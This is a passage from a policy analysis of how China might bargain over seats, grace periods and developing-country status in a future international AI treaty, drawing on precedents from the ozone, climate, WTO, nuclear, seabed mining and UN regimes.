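Kastner and colleagues argue that a rising power with poor outside options will invest in a regime because it needs the regime to succeed. A rising power with good outside options will free ride if the others can manage without it. If they cannot, it will threaten to withhold support until it wins concessions, a strategy Kastner and colleagues call hold-up. They test the theory on North Korea's nuclear programme and the regulation of international finance. Their book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), adds chapters on Central Asia and on climate talks, where they see China moving from hold-up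 to investment.

The book has no chapter on ozone, but the London bargain fits the theory well. China could wait because it could go on making CFCs for its own market, and a phase-out that left out more than a billion future refrigerator owners would have failed in the end. Once the parties offered money and extra years to comply, and made trade harder for outsiders, waiting became less attractive and China joined.

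An AI treaty would need China even more than the ozone treaty did. In 1990 the countries outside the ozone treaty made less than a tenth of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and their bargaining power came from what they might make later. China is already the second power in AI, and the United States would be very unlikely to agree to stop training large models while Chinese companies carried on. China would also do reasonably well without a treaty, because it has capable companies and a large home market, although American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. Kastner and colleagues' theory would therefore predict that China holds out for concessions.

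The theory doesn't predict which concessions China would seek. China could demand ten extra years, but it could also demand an end to the chip controls or a permanent seat with a veto. The theory supports the forecast that China would bargain hard, but so do several views of what China wants. The theory also allows for China's position to change. If Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of advanced AI systems, having no treaty would look much worse to them, and they would have reason to invest in one and ask for less.

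### Outside the climate treaty's list

China's position in climate law comes from its absence from Annex I, the 1992 climate convention's list of industrialised countries. Annex I countries had to adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. The richest, listed in Annex II, also had to help developing countries meet their costs. According to the International Court of Justice, the Kyoto Protocol required 37 developed and formerly communist states and the European Union to bring their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. China had no target, although it had become the largest emitter of carbon dioxide by 2008.

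The parties have rarely changed the lists. They took Turkey off Annex II in 2001 and later added Malta and Cyprus to Annex I, as Badanova (2025) recounts in *Dynamic differentiation and common but differentiated responsibilities under the Paris Agreement*. She calls the process highly political. The convention also requires the approval of the party concerned, so the other parties could not move China into Annex I against its will.

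The Paris Agreement of 2015 loosened the division. It refers to developed and developing countries without defining either or citing the old lists. It says developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, and encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. It also says that states' different responsibilities apply "in the light of different national circumstances". Badanova cites the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani, who describes this phrase as a compromise between the United States and China. The phrase let China keep its developing-country label while allowing the United States to say that the label's requirements would change as China grew.

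China's earlier pledges mostly concerned emissions per unit of economic output, which can fall while total emissions rise. In September 2025 President Xi Jinping announced the country's first target for an absolute cut. China would reduce its net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035, and would try to do better. Xi did not give a year or a figure for the peak. As with HFCs, a higher peak would make the target easier to meet.

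China's climate record can support either side of the argument. China first promised an absolute cut in emissions 33 years after the UN climate convention, the cut is modest, and its payments to poorer countries remain voluntary. But no rule forced it to take on this kind of target, which the Paris Agreement expects of developed countries.

An AI treaty could not easily give China a developing country's terms for as long as the climate treaty did. The climate list lasted because negotiators wrote it when China was poor and then needed China's consent to change it. China would enter AI negotiations as the world's second-largest economy, with companies that already train some of the most capable models.

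### Strict terms at the WTO

China had much less bargaining power in trade. It joined the WTO in December 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation, and declared itself a developing country. But Lenk notes that it had to accept far stricter terms than most other developing members, which trade lawyers call "WTO-plus" commitments.

When China joined the WTO, it accepted stricter terms than the developing countries that had founded the organisation in 1995. Developing countries can support a crop by up to 10 per cent of the value of its production without counting the money against their subsidy limit. The share for developed countries is 5 per cent, and China settled for 8.5 per cent. China also had to meet the WTO's full standard on patents and copyright from its first day, whereas the founding developing countries had until 2000. For twelve years, other members could restrict sudden increases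 in imports from China under a looser test than the one for other countries' goods.

China got an extra three years to open importing and exporting to all companies, and an extra five to let foreign banks do business with Chinese customers in local currency. It bargained for these periods line by line, and they did not follow automatically from developing-country status.

Outside options help explain why the WTO case differed from ozone. The WTO was already working without China. China wanted secure access to foreign markets, above all in the United States, where Congress could revisit China's trade status every year. The existing members could therefore set demanding terms for entry.

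The label was more useful to China after it joined. According to Lenk, China sometimes invoked special and differential treatment to ask for flexibility in new talks on farming, climate and fisheries subsidies, though people dispute how much such claims have influenced the results. China gave up making these claims in September 2025.

These two histories suggest different outcomes for AI, depending on how the treaty starts. Under Belfield's chip agreement, China would be an applicant, as it was at the WTO, and might have to accept harsher terms than other latecomers. A treaty that caps training everywhere would need China's agreement from the start, so China would be in the same position as in London in 1990.

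### Duties scaled to capacity in AI

In November 2025 the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposed an arrangement for AI similar to the climate and trade rules. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event the Chinese government hosted in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The expert contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Russia, Brazil and elsewhere, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself.

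The report is not government policy, and its preface describes it only as a reference for others. But it repeatedly praises official Chinese initiatives, and an organisation so close to the government is unlikely to have published proposals that Beijing strongly opposed. The report is therefore reasonable evidence of what Chinese officials would accept, but weak evidence of what they would demand.

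Its third chapter, on inequality between countries, argues that developing countries often carry heavy compliance burdens under international AI rules but have little influence on them. According to the chapter, only seven of the UN's 193 members have taken part in all seven major recent AI governance initiatives, while 118 have taken part in none. (The seven countries are the members of the G7, so China belongs to neither group.) The chapter recommends sharing responsibilities according to each country's development level, technological capacity and governance foundation. "Technologically leading developers" would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and those affected by the models would have a right to supervise.

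The appendix repeats the three criteria and cites as precedents the climate convention's common but differentiated responsibilities and the WTO's special and differential treatment. Elsewhere the report recommends AI development funds, controlled sharing of algorithms and computing power, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed development targets. It doesn't propose a grace period, permanent seats or vetoes.

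The report also doesn't put China in any class. It mentions China as a country whose rules and initiatives others might learn from, and once in a comparison of investment. The third chapter says that private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times as large in the United States as in China. (The ratio is right, but the chapter gives the sums as $10.91 billion and $930 million, a tenth of their true size.) It also says that a hundred large companies account for about 40 per cent of the world's corporate research spending, and that most are based in the United States, the European Union or Japan. From these passages alone, a reader would take China for one of the countries that are behind.

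The fourth chapter assigns duties to governments, companies, researchers and the public. All governments would have to pass AI laws, test and certify high-risk systems and report regularly on what they had done. The chapter doesn't divide them into leading and lagging states, although international organisations would help those with weaker technology. Companies' duties would depend on their place in the supply chain. Developers of frontier systems would build in safety from the design stage, while companies that only use them would check them before and during use.

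That makes the phrase "technologically leading developers" important, and the report leaves open whether it means companies or countries. If it means companies, as "developers" usually does in AI policy, DeepSeek and Alibaba would owe the same duties as OpenAI, whatever class China was in. If it means countries, somebody would have to decide whether China is a leading one.

### Which measure would put China where

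The report's three criteria would classify China differently. Its development level gives it a good claim to lighter duties, since its income per person is around $13,000 a year, about a sixth of the American figure. Its technological capacity would probably put it in the top class, because its models trail the American leaders by months, while most countries have no frontier models. Its governance foundation is also strong. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and in September 2025 it began requiring labels on AI-generated content, a rule that the World Internet Conference recommends to other countries as a reference.

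The World Internet Conference does not assign weights or thresholds to the criteria or say who would apply them. The precedents in its appendix do not resolve this, because WTO members declare their own status while the climate convention lists countries by name. China would do well if countries declared their own status, but its status under a list would depend on who wrote the list and when.

The unit of measurement could matter just as much. The ozone treaty's per-person limit suited China, and a treaty that counted computing power per person would as well. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so with equal computing power it would have only about a quarter as much per person. By total computing power, or by the size of its largest training run, China would rank second or close to it.

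A per-person measure made some sense for refrigerators, because more people need more of them and the damage to the ozone layer grows with the amount of chemicals released. It makes less sense for the dangers that a frontier AI treaty would address, because a single company can train a dangerous model, and the danger doesn't depend on the population of the company's country. China could make a better case for a per-person measure in the parts of a treaty that share out chips, money or access to models, where need grows with population.

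### A status that can change

In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' climate change obligations, the International Court of Justice considered the phrase about national circumstances that the United States and China had settled on for the Paris Agreement. The court read the phrase as recognising that "the status of a State as developed or developing is not static" and depends on an assessment of the state's current circumstances.

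The court went further on due diligence, the legal standard for how much care a state must take to prevent harm. It held that a label such as "developing country" is not enough to establish what a country can do, and that the standard rises as a country's economy and capacity grow. By this reasoning, China would have to take more care in 2025 than in 1992, even if everyone still called it a developing country.

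China had argued before the court for a narrower answer, that states' climate obligations come only from the UN climate treaties, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, an explainer on the case. The court's Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin, wrote separately to object to another passage, in which the majority placed states on a spectrum from most to least developed. In between are countries that have progressed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal. Xue counted about 110 countries in this middle group and wrote that the new division "has no legal basis in the treaties". She also argued that emissions per person in most of these countries remain relatively low, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Climate Protection and the "Global North-South Divide"* (2025). Judges do not speak for their governments, but a defender of China's present status would make the same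 objection.

The opinion doesn't move China into another category. It isn't binding, it concerns climate law, and it names no body to carry out the assessment. Badanova finds that the court left open whether a country's category should change by political decision, by the country's own declaration or automatically. States disagreed about this during the case. Argentina wanted to keep the 1992 lists, Japan argued that categories can evolve, and South Africa suggested that countries might identify themselves as developed in future.

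The opinion could still weaken a Chinese claim in AI talks, because other governments could quote it to show that the world's highest court thinks developing status can end. According to a commentary on ReliefWeb, the opinion gives more practical weight to what countries can do now than to their historical responsibility. In climate talks, China has always been able to answer that Western countries polluted the atmosphere first. AI has no comparable stock of past damage, so China would have to base its claim mostly on its present circumstances, which in AI are far better than its income per person suggests.

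If China wanted lasting developing-country terms, its negotiators would do better to ask for a list of countries that nobody could change without the consent of the country concerned, as in the climate convention. If inspectors instead tested technological capacity every year or two, China could lose those terms as soon as a Chinese company released a leading model.

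## The case that China would want the seat and the lighter duties together

A third view is that China would seek both the seat and lighter duties, because it would not have to choose between them. A country's label, benefits, seat and duties can come from different clauses or different treaties. China could sit with the United States on a council of leading AI powers, keep calling itself a developing country, and still accept fewer duties than the United States. It has managed something close to this in nuclear arms control, trade, climate finance and seabed mining, though the mix of label, benefits, seat and duties was different in each.

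### Nuclear rank without nuclear cuts

China makes full use of its rank as a nuclear-weapon state, which it has held under the NPT since joining in 1992. In its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the State Council Information Office credits China with reviving the regular talks of the "P5" after a deadlock in 2019. The P5 are the five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. China also coordinated the group for a year from August 2024.

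On disarmament, however, the government sets China apart from the two biggest nuclear powers. It says countries "possessing the largest nuclear arsenals" have "special and primary responsibilities" to make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts, while all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The passage doesn't name the two countries, but the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* identifies them as Russia and the United States.

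The difference in numbers is real. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) puts the figure at 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). The other figures in the table are estimates by SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists, reported in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

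| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,800 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| China | 600–620 | about 34 |

China's nuclear stockpile is about a sixth the size of America's. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but SIPRI thinks China added only about 20 in 2025, and it would have to add four or five times as many each year to get there. Even 1,000 warheads would be little more than a quarter of the present American stockpile.

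The argument also draws on a principle that the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus in 1978, that the nuclear-weapon states with the most important arsenals bear a special responsibility for disarmament. In 1982 China told the UN that the other nuclear powers should follow once the two superpowers had stopped testing and making nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. Washington and Moscow have since cut their stockpiles by more than four-fifths, although both still modernise their weapons. But China has dropped the figure of one half and now asks for "drastic" reductions. Unlike a grace period under the ozone treaty, this condition has no end date, and China alone can judge when the Americans and Russians have cut enough.

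The three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 left this position intact. Trump had wanted to bring China into arms reduction talks, but in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cuts. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reported that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis channel among the three. China had met the two largest nuclear powers as an equal without accepting any arms limits.

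Xi called in Shenzhen for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, as China has for decades. But his foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had earlier dismissed China joining three-way disarmament talks as unreasonable and unrealistic, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). Beijing would rather have the nuclear powers promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. China already has that policy, so it would give up little by making the promise, while the United States and Russia would have to change theirs.

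China is more willing to take steps that it can later stop. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that China voluntarily warned other countries before missile tests in 2024 and 2026, yet has rejected calls for new agreements that would require it to. China might also accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three powers, because that would leave it room to grow. It probably would not reach 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has.

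American officials see this as claiming rank without accepting responsibility. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior arms control official, complained that China's arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations and no controls", as AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026) reported. He was exaggerating a little, since China gives notice of some launches, but no treaty caps its arsenal.

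China can use its smaller arsenal to justify lighter nuclear duties without calling itself a developing country. It could make a similar case about AI, since the United States has more computing power and trains the leading models. China could accept a seat beside the United States and still insist that the Americans stop first. This is an extrapolation from China's nuclear policy, not a position it has announced on AI.

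### Giving up new benefits at the WTO

In trade, China has given up claims to new benefits for developing countries, though it still calls itself one. On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a meeting at the UN in New York that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. If WTO members agreed on tighter limits for farm subsidies, for example, China could no longer ask for extra years to comply on the ground that it is a developing country. Su Qingyi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said China would be treated the same as developed countries, according to a China Daily article that CCPIT republished as *China won't seek special treatment in WTO pacts* (2025).

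Under the promise, China keeps any existing rights to special treatment under WTO agreements, including the farm-subsidy allowance from its entry terms, according to CGTN's *What China's decision to forgo seeking new SDT in WTO means* (2025). It also keeps any special terms it has already agreed with other members in ongoing talks. Kanth (2025), in *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status*, quotes this exception from the position paper China sent to the WTO the day after Li's speech.

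In the same position paper, China wrote that its decision applies only within the WTO and does not "constitute any precedent" for its status or treatment under any other treaty. So the announcement is weak evidence that China would waive developing-country terms in an AI agreement.

Chinese officials insist that status and treatment are separate. They present developing-country status as a fact about China, settled when it joined the WTO, and special treatment as a right that comes with the status. In their view, China keeps that right even if it declines to use it. Li Chenggang, China's chief trade representative, said China would maintain its "status and identity" as a developing country. Li Yihong, its senior envoy at the WTO, said in Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) that the decision applied only to China. She said other developing countries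 could still ask for special treatment, and China would defend their right to it.

The distinction is also politically useful. If China had announced that it was no longer a developing country, other governments could have quoted the announcement in climate talks, where the label still limits China's obligations. They could also have used China's reasons to argue that India or Brazil should give up the label too. By waiving the treatment instead, China answered an American and European complaint without giving its critics a new argument.

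China gave up little with the waiver. Bloomberg's *China to stop claiming special WTO benefits that rankled U.S* (2025) quotes Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, who expected "little practical effect" because the WTO had hardly any negotiations under way. China had also been claiming less special treatment for years. The WTO's agreement on customs procedures, concluded in 2013, lets developing members sort its provisions into those they will apply at once, those they want more time for, and those they want both more time and outside help for. China put 94 per cent of the provisions in the first group, four provisions in the second and none in the third.

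The WTO case shows that Beijing values the developing-country label enough to keep it after giving up future claims to the benefits. Because the WTO has no permanent seats, the case isn't evidence of whether China would make concessions to get one.

### Voluntary climate finance

China can give climate finance without being legally obliged to. The Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide finance to developing ones but only encourages other countries to do so. Because China is classed as a developing country, it did not have to contribute to the earlier goal of $100 billion a year. Bloomberg notes that both Europe and the United States criticised this exemption.

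When governments negotiated a new climate finance goal in Baku in November 2024, the United States and the European Union wanted China and the rich Gulf states to share the obligation, and China refused. Under the final deal, developed countries take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, as part of a wider call for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. The text encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily.

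Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Baku conference that China had "provided and mobilised" more than 177 billion yuan (about $24.5 billion) for other developing countries' climate projects since 2016. Developed countries use the same verbs when they report on their own obligations. The sum comes to around $3 billion a year, or 1 per cent of the new annual goal.

The Baku text also lets governments count all climate lending by multilateral development banks towards the goal. China is a shareholder in several of these banks and the largest shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Some lending that China backs can therefore count towards the goal, even though China has no duty to meet it.

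China keeps the developing-country label here, gets credit for its generosity and avoids the donor's obligation. Developed countries must report every two years on the finance they provide and expect to provide, whereas China may choose what to report, which countries to help and when to stop. Ding's total did not separate grants from loans, so nobody could tell from it how much the recipients would have to repay.

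Under a comparable arrangement for AI, China could offer other countries training courses, computing power or free models, and publicize all of it, while refusing to let a treaty body bill it.

### A pioneer investor on the seabed

The rules for seabed mining create both a privileged rank and an easier way to obtain it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals beneath international waters the common heritage of mankind. By then, several governments and companies had spent heavily searching for manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. They wanted to protect their investments before the treaty came into force.

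The conference that wrote the convention gave them this protection in its Resolution II. A qualifying "pioneer investor" could register an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres that only it could explore, and would later have to give up as much as half of it. Pioneers would also have priority for permission to produce minerals over every other applicant except the treaty body's own mining company.

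To qualify, an investor had to have spent at least $30 million on seabed work, a tenth of it on finding and evaluating a particular area. Resolution II named France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four international consortia as candidates and required them to have spent the money by 1 January 1983. It gave any developing state that signed the convention until 1 January 1985. The treaty's preparatory commission registered China's national seabed association on 5 March 1991, after it had registered investors from the four named countries. The Chinese association's area was in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

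This is the most direct precedent for a state getting into a privileged class on developing-country terms, but two details weaken it. It isn't clear that China needed the extra two years, since its ships had begun collecting nodules in the 1970s. The concession also applied only to entry. Once registered, China had on paper the same fees and duties as the other pioneers, such as training people from developing countries and exploring areas set aside for the treaty body.

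China has since combined the two kinds of standing more fully. The International Seabed Authority, which manages mining under the convention, reserves some areas for developing countries and its own mining company. In 2017 China Minmetals, a state-owned firm, signed a contract to explore some of these reserved areas. But China has also held one of the four seats on the Authority's 36-member Council for large consumers and importers of the metals to be mined. If the Council cannot reach consensus, three of those four members can block most major decisions.

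Under one treaty, China has had both a seat because its economy is large and access to reserved areas of the ocean floor because it is a developing country. Other governments had little reason to object when they wrote the rules, because China was poor, the ocean floor was vast, and nobody was mining it commercially. A second exploration area for China took nothing away from France's, but an extra year of training for Chinese AI companies would worry their American competitors far more.

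### Different messages for different audiences

The political scientist Pu Xiaoyu offers an explanation for this behaviour in *Rebranding China* (2019). He argues that China's leaders adjust the status they display to suit different audiences, and that, contrary to a common assumption, a rising power does not always want others to think more highly of it. At home, the leaders have reason to show that China has become a great power. Abroad, they sometimes present it as a fragile developing country, because a reputation for strength can frighten neighbours and lead other governments to demand more money and effort from China.

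One of Pu's examples is the aircraft carrier, which is expensive and vulnerable to missiles but impresses citizens who associate carriers with great powers. Chinese leaders have also played down the country's status. When Americans suggested in 2009 that the two countries might run world affairs as a "G2", Premier Wen Jiabao told Barack Obama that China disagreed and was still a developing country. The title would have flattered many Chinese citizens, but it would also have come with expectations.

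The WTO announcement looks like an attempt to address two foreign audiences at once. Trivium China's *China to forgo developing country perks at WTO* (2025), a note by a China policy consultancy, observes that Beijing gave ground to Washington and Brussels while posing as a champion of poorer countries. Li's phrase "responsible major developing country" offered something to both audiences. Lenk makes a similar point and adds that keeping its developing-country status made other developing countries less likely to feel that China had abandoned them.

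China also sends mixed messages on AI. In the arms control white paper, the government asks for developing countries to have more say in making rules for new technologies. A few pages later, it urges all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. The paper doesn't explicitly put China in either group, and a reader could put China in both.

Pu's theory explains the signals better than it predicts treaty terms. China's leaders can tell the public at home that they have won a top seat and tell African governments that China is still a developing country like theirs, but both audiences can read the same treaty. A seat that the leaders celebrated at home would give foreign governments an argument for heavier duties. A simpler explanation for the four cases is that China took the best terms available in each negotiation and never set out to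 combine high status with lighter duties. The two explanations lead to different forecasts if a treaty requires China to make concessions to get both. A government that needs to satisfy both audiences would concede something to keep the developing-country label, while one that was only bargaining would give up the label for a good enough offer.

### When one treaty sets the same limit for everyone

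China's successes have mostly come where duties are voluntary or where separate forums set rank and duties. The NPT recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, but the limits on American and Russian warheads were in bilateral treaties that China never joined. The Paris Agreement leaves China's climate finance to its own discretion. At the WTO, China could drop its claims to future benefits without reopening old agreements. China's partners did not have to put both its privileges and a smaller share of a common burden into one document in any of these cases.

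The United Nations comes closer to that. China has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, and for decades it paid very little in UN dues. These depend on national income, with a discount for countries whose income per person is low. In 2000 China's share of the regular budget was about 1 per cent, well below its share of the world economy. But the General Assembly recalculates the shares every three years, and China's has risen to 20 per cent, close behind the American 22 per cent.

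The UN divides peacekeeping costs on a separate scale, and the permanent members pay more than their normal share to make up for discounts to poorer countries. The General Assembly justifies this surcharge by their special responsibility for peace and security. China uses nearly the same phrase when it discusses American and Russian responsibility for nuclear disarmament, but on the Security Council China is one of the countries with the special responsibility. It now pays almost 24 per cent of the peacekeeping budget. The UN has therefore let China combine a top seat with a developing country's discount, but the discount shrank as China grew richer, and the seat came with a surcharge.

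Financial obligations are also easier to vary between countries than a ban. Under the chemical weapons ban, China has a council seat but no lighter duties. By the end of 2024, inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times, more than in any other member state, and 508 of those visits were to civilian factories. These figures come from a Chinese government white paper, which cites them as evidence of good conduct. China has more declared industrial sites than any other member, so a uniform rule produces more inspections there. A uniform rule for large data centres would likewise produce more inspections in any country with many of them.

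The MIRI draft also sets the same ceiling for every country. China might ask for an exemption that let it keep training larger models for five years, along with a say in when other countries must stop. The United States would then be voting alongside a country that was still free to do what the United States had just given up.

China could more easily combine the seat with lighter duties in other parts of such a treaty. It could accept the common ceiling and its seat, then ask to pay a smaller share of the budget because its income per person is lower. It could also keep the developing-country label in the preamble and receive technical help with monitoring equipment. These concessions would be much smaller than a delay. The draft would still need rewriting to allow them, since it has the two council members pay for the regular budget.

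China could more easily get both the seat and the lighter duties through several agreements than through one. AI diplomacy is already divided among several forums. Before the Shenzhen summit, American, Chinese and Russian officials had explored an understanding on AI in nuclear command and control, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Khaama Press' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Cuts With Putin and Xi* (2026). The joint declaration did not mention AI, but Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good. China takes part in such talks as one of two or three great powers, while at the UN and in WAICO it can speak as a developing country about access and aid.

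If China wants both a frontier power's seat and a developing country's terms, its negotiators have a reason to negotiate training limits with Washington and settle money, chips and technical help elsewhere. The United States would have a reason to put everything in one treaty, so that China could get its seat only by accepting the same training limits.

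## The case that China would refuse ranked membership altogether

A fourth view is that Chinese officials mean what they say about AI. In speeches and policy papers, they argue that every state has the same right to develop the technology, that governments should agree on rules through the United Nations, and that small groups of countries should not decide for the rest. If China kept to these positions, it would turn down a frontier power's seat. It would also find it awkward to ask for a grace period, since giving only some members more time also ranks them.

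The view that China would refuse ranked membership altogether is the closest to what Beijing has written about AI. But it is hard to reconcile with China's record in older treaties, where it has accepted privileged seats and lighter duties whenever they were offered.

### Equal rights and equal rules

China set out its position in four main texts over less than three years.

| Text | Date | What it asks of leading AI states |
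| --- | --- | --- |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October 2023 | Help developing countries, form no exclusive groups that hold others back, use restraint in military AI |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 | 1 July 2024 | Help developing countries build skills and infrastructure, keep markets open |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | Support developing countries with infrastructure, laboratories, training and data |
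| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | 17 July 2026 | Share technology, stop using national security as a broad reason to restrict it |

None of the four calls for delaying China's duties or for the leading states to stop training larger models. The leading states' main duty is to share what they have.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. Under the initiative, all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China also asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". Equal rules are hard to reconcile with special terms for developing countries. The initiative proposes risk tiers for AI systems, but no tiers for states.

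In the initiative, China objects to exclusive groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI", rather than to all such groups. American and Chinese officials could discuss AI accidents between themselves without breaking that principle, but they could hardly form a two-member council to decide whether an Indian company may train a large model, as the MIRI draft proposes.

China drafted resolution 78/311, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote and with American support. The resolution covers only civilian AI and is not binding. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Chinese diplomats can quote against American chip controls.

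China published the Action Plan the same day Premier Li Qiang warned a Shanghai conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI and calls for respect for national sovereignty and differences in development. It contains no claim to lighter duties based on those differences, though a Chinese negotiator could try to make one.

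Xi's July 2026 speech covered openness, human control of AI, learning between civilisations and a large role for the UN, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, a critical Australian commentary. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He also objected to putting one country's security above others', as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported. In both accounts, Xi offered to help developing countries and did not ask for extra time for China.

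Putting AI under the UN might still leave states unequal, because the UN itself gives some states more power than others. The IAEA reports serious breaches of its safeguards to the Security Council, where China has a veto. If an AI agency did the same, China could block penalties without a special seat in the agency.

Other UN bodies are less hierarchical. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, so at most four can come from the United States and China combined. In its 2023 initiative, China supported talks within the UN on an international AI institution but didn't specify its voting rules.

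### Refused by the missile regime

China has been outside an exclusive rule-making group before. In 1987 the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement to limit exports of missiles, drones and their parts. Its strictest rules cover systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China had no part in writing the rules, yet in 1991 and 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan.

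China adapted to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) without being a member. It promised in 1992 to observe the original guidelines, pledged in 2000 not to help other countries build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and published its own list of controlled missile exports in 2002. It applied to join in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not agree to admit it at their Seoul meeting that October. The United States in particular doubted that Beijing was stopping Chinese companies from selling missile technology to countries such as Iran and North Korea. China is still not a member, while India joined in June 2016.

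This could support the case that China would refuse ranked membership. China had to follow rules it hadn't written, and complying did not win it a say in them. Chinese officials could reasonably fear the same from an AI agreement built around the countries that make advanced chips.

China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. It objected to being left out, and there is little sign that it thought the group itself illegitimate. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group the same year and later used its membership to hold up India's application. The missile case is therefore better evidence that China dislikes groups that exclude it than that it opposes exclusive groups on principle.

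By 2021, two years after the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist, China was making the broader argument at the UN. That December the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions. The resolution expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urges governments to drop restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. Most Western governments voted against it because they thought it would weaken the existing export control groups. China has since brought further resolutions on the subject.

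The resolutions say developing countries are the ones harmed, which lets China present its own dispute with Washington as a grievance that most of the world shares. They ask for access rather than more time. The ozone treaty's terms for developing countries also included technology, so the two demands overlap, but China could get everything these resolutions ask for without developing-country status.

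China doesn't always follow the principle when it is the supplier. The Strategist calls Xi's complaint about national security "particularly rich", because Beijing has itself turned trade, data and access to rare earths into security matters. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and China controls most of their processing.

### An organisation open to any government

China is trying to give its principles an institution through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said then that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in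 global AI cooperation body* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi again welcomed all parties in June 2026.

For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Then 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twelve are in Asia, ten are in Africa, and the others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela (full list in Supercar Blondie, *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*).

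Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. No G7 or EU country signed at the launch, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. China appears to be the only member with companies close to the AI frontier.

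WAICO's official aims are broad. The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective. The Russian business site Klerk adds practical tasks, such as helping members coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine.

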